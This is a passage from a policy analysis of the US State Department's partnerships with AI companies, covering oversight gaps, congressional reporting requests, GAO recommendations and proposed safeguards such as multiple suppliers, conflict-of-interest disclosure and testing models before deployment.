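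- a secure AI platform for the whole department, with a board drawn from several bureaus to audit every major model upgrade;
- a negotiation lab, built with an AI company, where diplomats could rehearse talks against a simulated opponent;
- a consular tool that screens visa applications, drafts refusal letters and answers routine emails, cutting routine processing time by at least a third;
- an early-warning system for conflicts, combining public data, satellite images and classified reports;
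- regular AI training for every Foreign Service officer, with promotion depending partly on skill in using AI;
- labelling rules for AI-generated images and video, at home and abroad.

Some of this has precedents. Britain's Foreign Office uses a language model to draft replies to emails about lost passports and marriage documents, and an officer approves or edits each one. The evidence that AI can predict conflicts is harder to judge. Slunkin cites a European Commission model with over 98% accuracy, but wars are rare. If 3% of countries had a war in a given year, a model that always predicted peace would be 97% accurate but miss every war.

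The negotiation lab could also create a conflict of interest, because the company that helped build it might have a stake in the talks. For example, diplomats might use the lab to prepare for negotiations over a digital tax that the company would have to pay. The lab's data would include cables and declassified reports. Slunkin wants diplomats and negotiation scholars to help shape the models, which would bring in other views, but he proposes no limits on what the company could learn or keep.

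His paper makes a good case for starting early but a poor one for informal deals, because its main proposal is a permanent platform with formal oversight, which takes years of groundwork. The audit board would also have to work quickly. If four suppliers each released a major version every three months, it would have 16 upgrades to check a year.

The department can also get companies' knowledge by hiring people, buying services or inviting experts to explain a subject. Its own staff built StateChat around commercial models. But it now has fewer people to do such work. Its Civil Service workforce fell from 12,831 in September 2024 to 11,246 in October 2025, a drop of about 12%, according to figures compiled by the Congressional Research Service.

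The State Department has also been slow to fix how it hires and keeps technology specialists. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026), a January letter from Congress's audit agency, listed 11 unfinished recommendations from a 2022 report on the problem. With fewer specialists, the department depends more on what companies tell it and is less able to notice when they are wrong.

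### Can the department correct its mistakes?

The department can correct a failing arrangement only if someone notices the failure. Inspectors examined ten of its partnerships and found that only one had ever been formally evaluated. The 2024 partnership appears to have lapsed without any public account of what it achieved, so the officials who designed later programmes had little to learn from.

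Correction worked well with StateChat. The department dealt with early testers' complaints before opening the tool to tens of thousands of people. The mistakes did little harm because the test was small and the users could say what was wrong.

Other mistakes are harder to undo. If Aeta families in the Philippines leave their homes to make way for the industrial site and no factories come, ending the agreement will not restore their old lives. Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days, but allied governments still remembered that it had imposed them without warning. "Try it and see" is a good rule for software tests and small pilots, but a bad one for decisions about land or about access to a service that a hospital or power company relies on.

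### Four objections and the best replies

The 2024 partnership illustrates the most common objection to non-binding promises, that they can disappear with the administration that made them. Defenders can reply that binding awards do not guarantee continuity either, since the Trump administration ended thousands of aid awards in 2025. Dropping a memorandum also costs almost nothing compared with ending binding awards. The Democratic minority on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) says the administration may need as much as $19.2 billion to finish terminating the awards that USAID used to manage.

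When the government cancels a project, a contractor can claim payment for finished work, but a clinic that planned around model credits promised in a memorandum has no such claim. A memorandum is therefore reasonable for an exchange of experts, but a partner that must hire staff or buy equipment needs a firmer agreement.

Short competitions also favour firms that already know what the department wants. Firms that learned of the Silicon Highway from its August announcement had only eight days to apply. But long procurements favour large contractors, which can pay people to write proposals for a year, while a start-up may run out of money first.

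That is a good argument against a year-long competition, but it does not justify leaving some firms eight days to apply. Commerce gave applicants to its AI export programme three months. Another month for Silicon Highway applicants would have delayed a two-year project only slightly, though the department would have had to start earlier to meet its September target.

Critics also worry that close partnerships let companies shape policy. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while technology companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts. The best reply is that officials cannot write sensible rules for AI without consulting the people who build it. Secrecy can also be justified, since publishing a model's weaknesses may help attackers.

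A supplier that the department cannot easily replace has leverage whether it signed a contract or a memorandum. But contracts at least leave records of who received money and for what. Officials who consult companies informally can still publish a list of participants and subjects without revealing how to break into a model.

The remaining objection is that Congress cannot tell whether these arrangements work. In 2022, for example, the department worked with Denmark on a pledge to use technology in support of democracy. Love-Grayer noted that it drew signatories from over 100 countries, including companies and civil society groups, but participation doesn't establish whether any government stopped spying on its critics. Defenders respond that diplomacy often takes years to produce results and that early measurements can mislead.

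The reply is a reason for Congress to be patient about influence, but not for it to wait for basic facts. The department knows how much money it has obligated, which companies have signed and whether a project has started, and it could report all of that within weeks.

### What overseers have asked for

The most specific request about Pax Silica comes from a Senate committee. The explanatory statement for its fiscal 2027 spending bill calls for a strategy on Pax Silica, foreign AI technologies and supply chains, economic-security cooperation and US interests, according to Bureaucracy Times. The committee published the bill the day after the San Francisco Declaration.

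The request is not law, but agencies usually follow such requests because the same committees write their next budget. It would carry more weight if the House and Senate included it in their final agreement. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B-National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026*, the joint statement for the previous year's budget, directed agencies to meet the reporting requirements in the House committee's report as well as its own.

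A short table would be more useful to Congress than a strategy. For each project, it would show how much Congress has appropriated, how much the department has obligated and paid, and what the recipient has delivered. Officials could update it every quarter. A strategy may not give Congress the information it most needs, because the department could describe its goals at length without saying who received money.

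Tucker reported that lawmakers also criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Their complaint was about policy across the government, but the description fits much of the State Department's recent experience. In June 2026, the State Department hosted a summit promoting American AI while another department was blocking foreigners from using two of the best American models.

GAO has concentrated on the department's own technology. In its January 2026 letter, it listed 95 open recommendations for the chief information officer, 71 of them too sensitive to publish. The public ones do not mention StateChat or Pax Silica, but several bear on how well the department can manage AI suppliers:

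- It should complete its inventory of AI uses, the list that lets outsiders see what it is running.
- It should track how many of its software licences staff use, so that it does not pay for unused ones.
- It should make sure that its information systems have valid security authorisations.
- It should keep full logs of activity on its systems, which investigators need after a cyberattack.

The incomplete inventory matters more as use grows. GAO found that the department reported 31 uses of AI in 2023 and 51 in 2024, with generative AI uses rising from one to 18. Across 11 agencies, total uses nearly doubled, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies told GAO that they struggled to follow federal policy while keeping up with the technology, which partly supports the complaint that rules lag behind AI.

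The GAO letter also shows progress by the department, which had dealt with hundreds of recommendations in the previous year and sent evidence that could close 73 of the remaining 95. Specific, numbered recommendations evidently can get results, at least when an agency cooperates.

In a report published days before the midterm elections, however, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee minority accuses the administration of refusing to cooperate with GAO investigations and audits. It also says the administration raised the threshold for independent audits of terminated foreign assistance contracts from $2.5 million to $50 million. The report is partisan and covers foreign policy in general. But if the threshold claim is right, auditors could miss many failed projects, because most of the AI awards the department has advertised are worth less than $50 million.

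The department's inspector general has a heavier workload as well. In December 2025 its office wrote that the department was running many more foreign aid programmes while reorganising itself, and that a lapse in government funding had also affected oversight (State Department OIG, 2025). The office still had an acting head in spring 2026 (State Department OIG, *Monthly Update*, 2026).

### Safeguards that need not slow things much

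Publishing agreements causes almost no delay, because officials can do it after signing. The department could post each memorandum with an AI company within 30 days, with genuine trade secrets removed. Existing disclosure rules show that this is practical, since the department took only about a month to hand over its El Salvador arrangements after a senator requested them. Congress would have to extend the right to make such requests so that it covers memoranda with American companies.

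Dated milestones make it harder for a project to lapse unnoticed. The Technology Modernization Fund pays for StateChat's development in stages as work progresses, so it can stop paying if the work stalls, though it is hard to prove that the stages caused StateChat's success. A deadline can help even when officials miss it. The order creating the AI export programme set a public launch date, so outsiders could see that Commerce was late.

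A memorandum could require the partners to meet after six months, publish what each had delivered and decide whether to continue. Under such a rule, the partners would have had to decide in March 2025 whether to keep the partnership with eight companies. The new administration might well have ended it, but applicants would have known that it was over.

**Having more than one supplier** has the clearest evidence, because StateChat kept working after the president banned Claude. The Silicon Highway may be harder to protect this way. Bureaucracy Times noted that the department had named no preferred technical standard for connecting the system to others, so each applicant must propose its own. That lets applicants look for a good design but could trap Panama with the first company it uses. The department could require the winner to document its connections and to hand over the data in a common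 format if another operator takes over.

**Conflict-of-interest disclosure** is also quick, since a company should already know which of its interests a project affects. The department requires it from Silicon Highway applicants. The evidence that it works is weaker. Inspectors found the department's initial vetting of partners mostly sound, which suggests that checks before signing are feasible but doesn't show that they changed any decision. Disclosure is probably more effective when the department also states how it handled the conflict, such as by moving a decision to another official or hiring an outside auditor.

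**Testing before wide use** takes longer than the other safeguards but can prevent serious mistakes. The Department of Veterans Affairs is an example of what can happen without it. FedScoop reported that the department gave clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, and the department's inspector general found risks to patient safety and a limited ability to monitor errors.

The State Department tested StateChat before its launch but had little time to test the replacement model in March 2026. It could prepare for the next change by keeping a standard set of translations, summaries and policy questions, with answers checked by its experts. Staff could test each new model on this set when it comes out, so they would already know its weaknesses if they had to switch to it.
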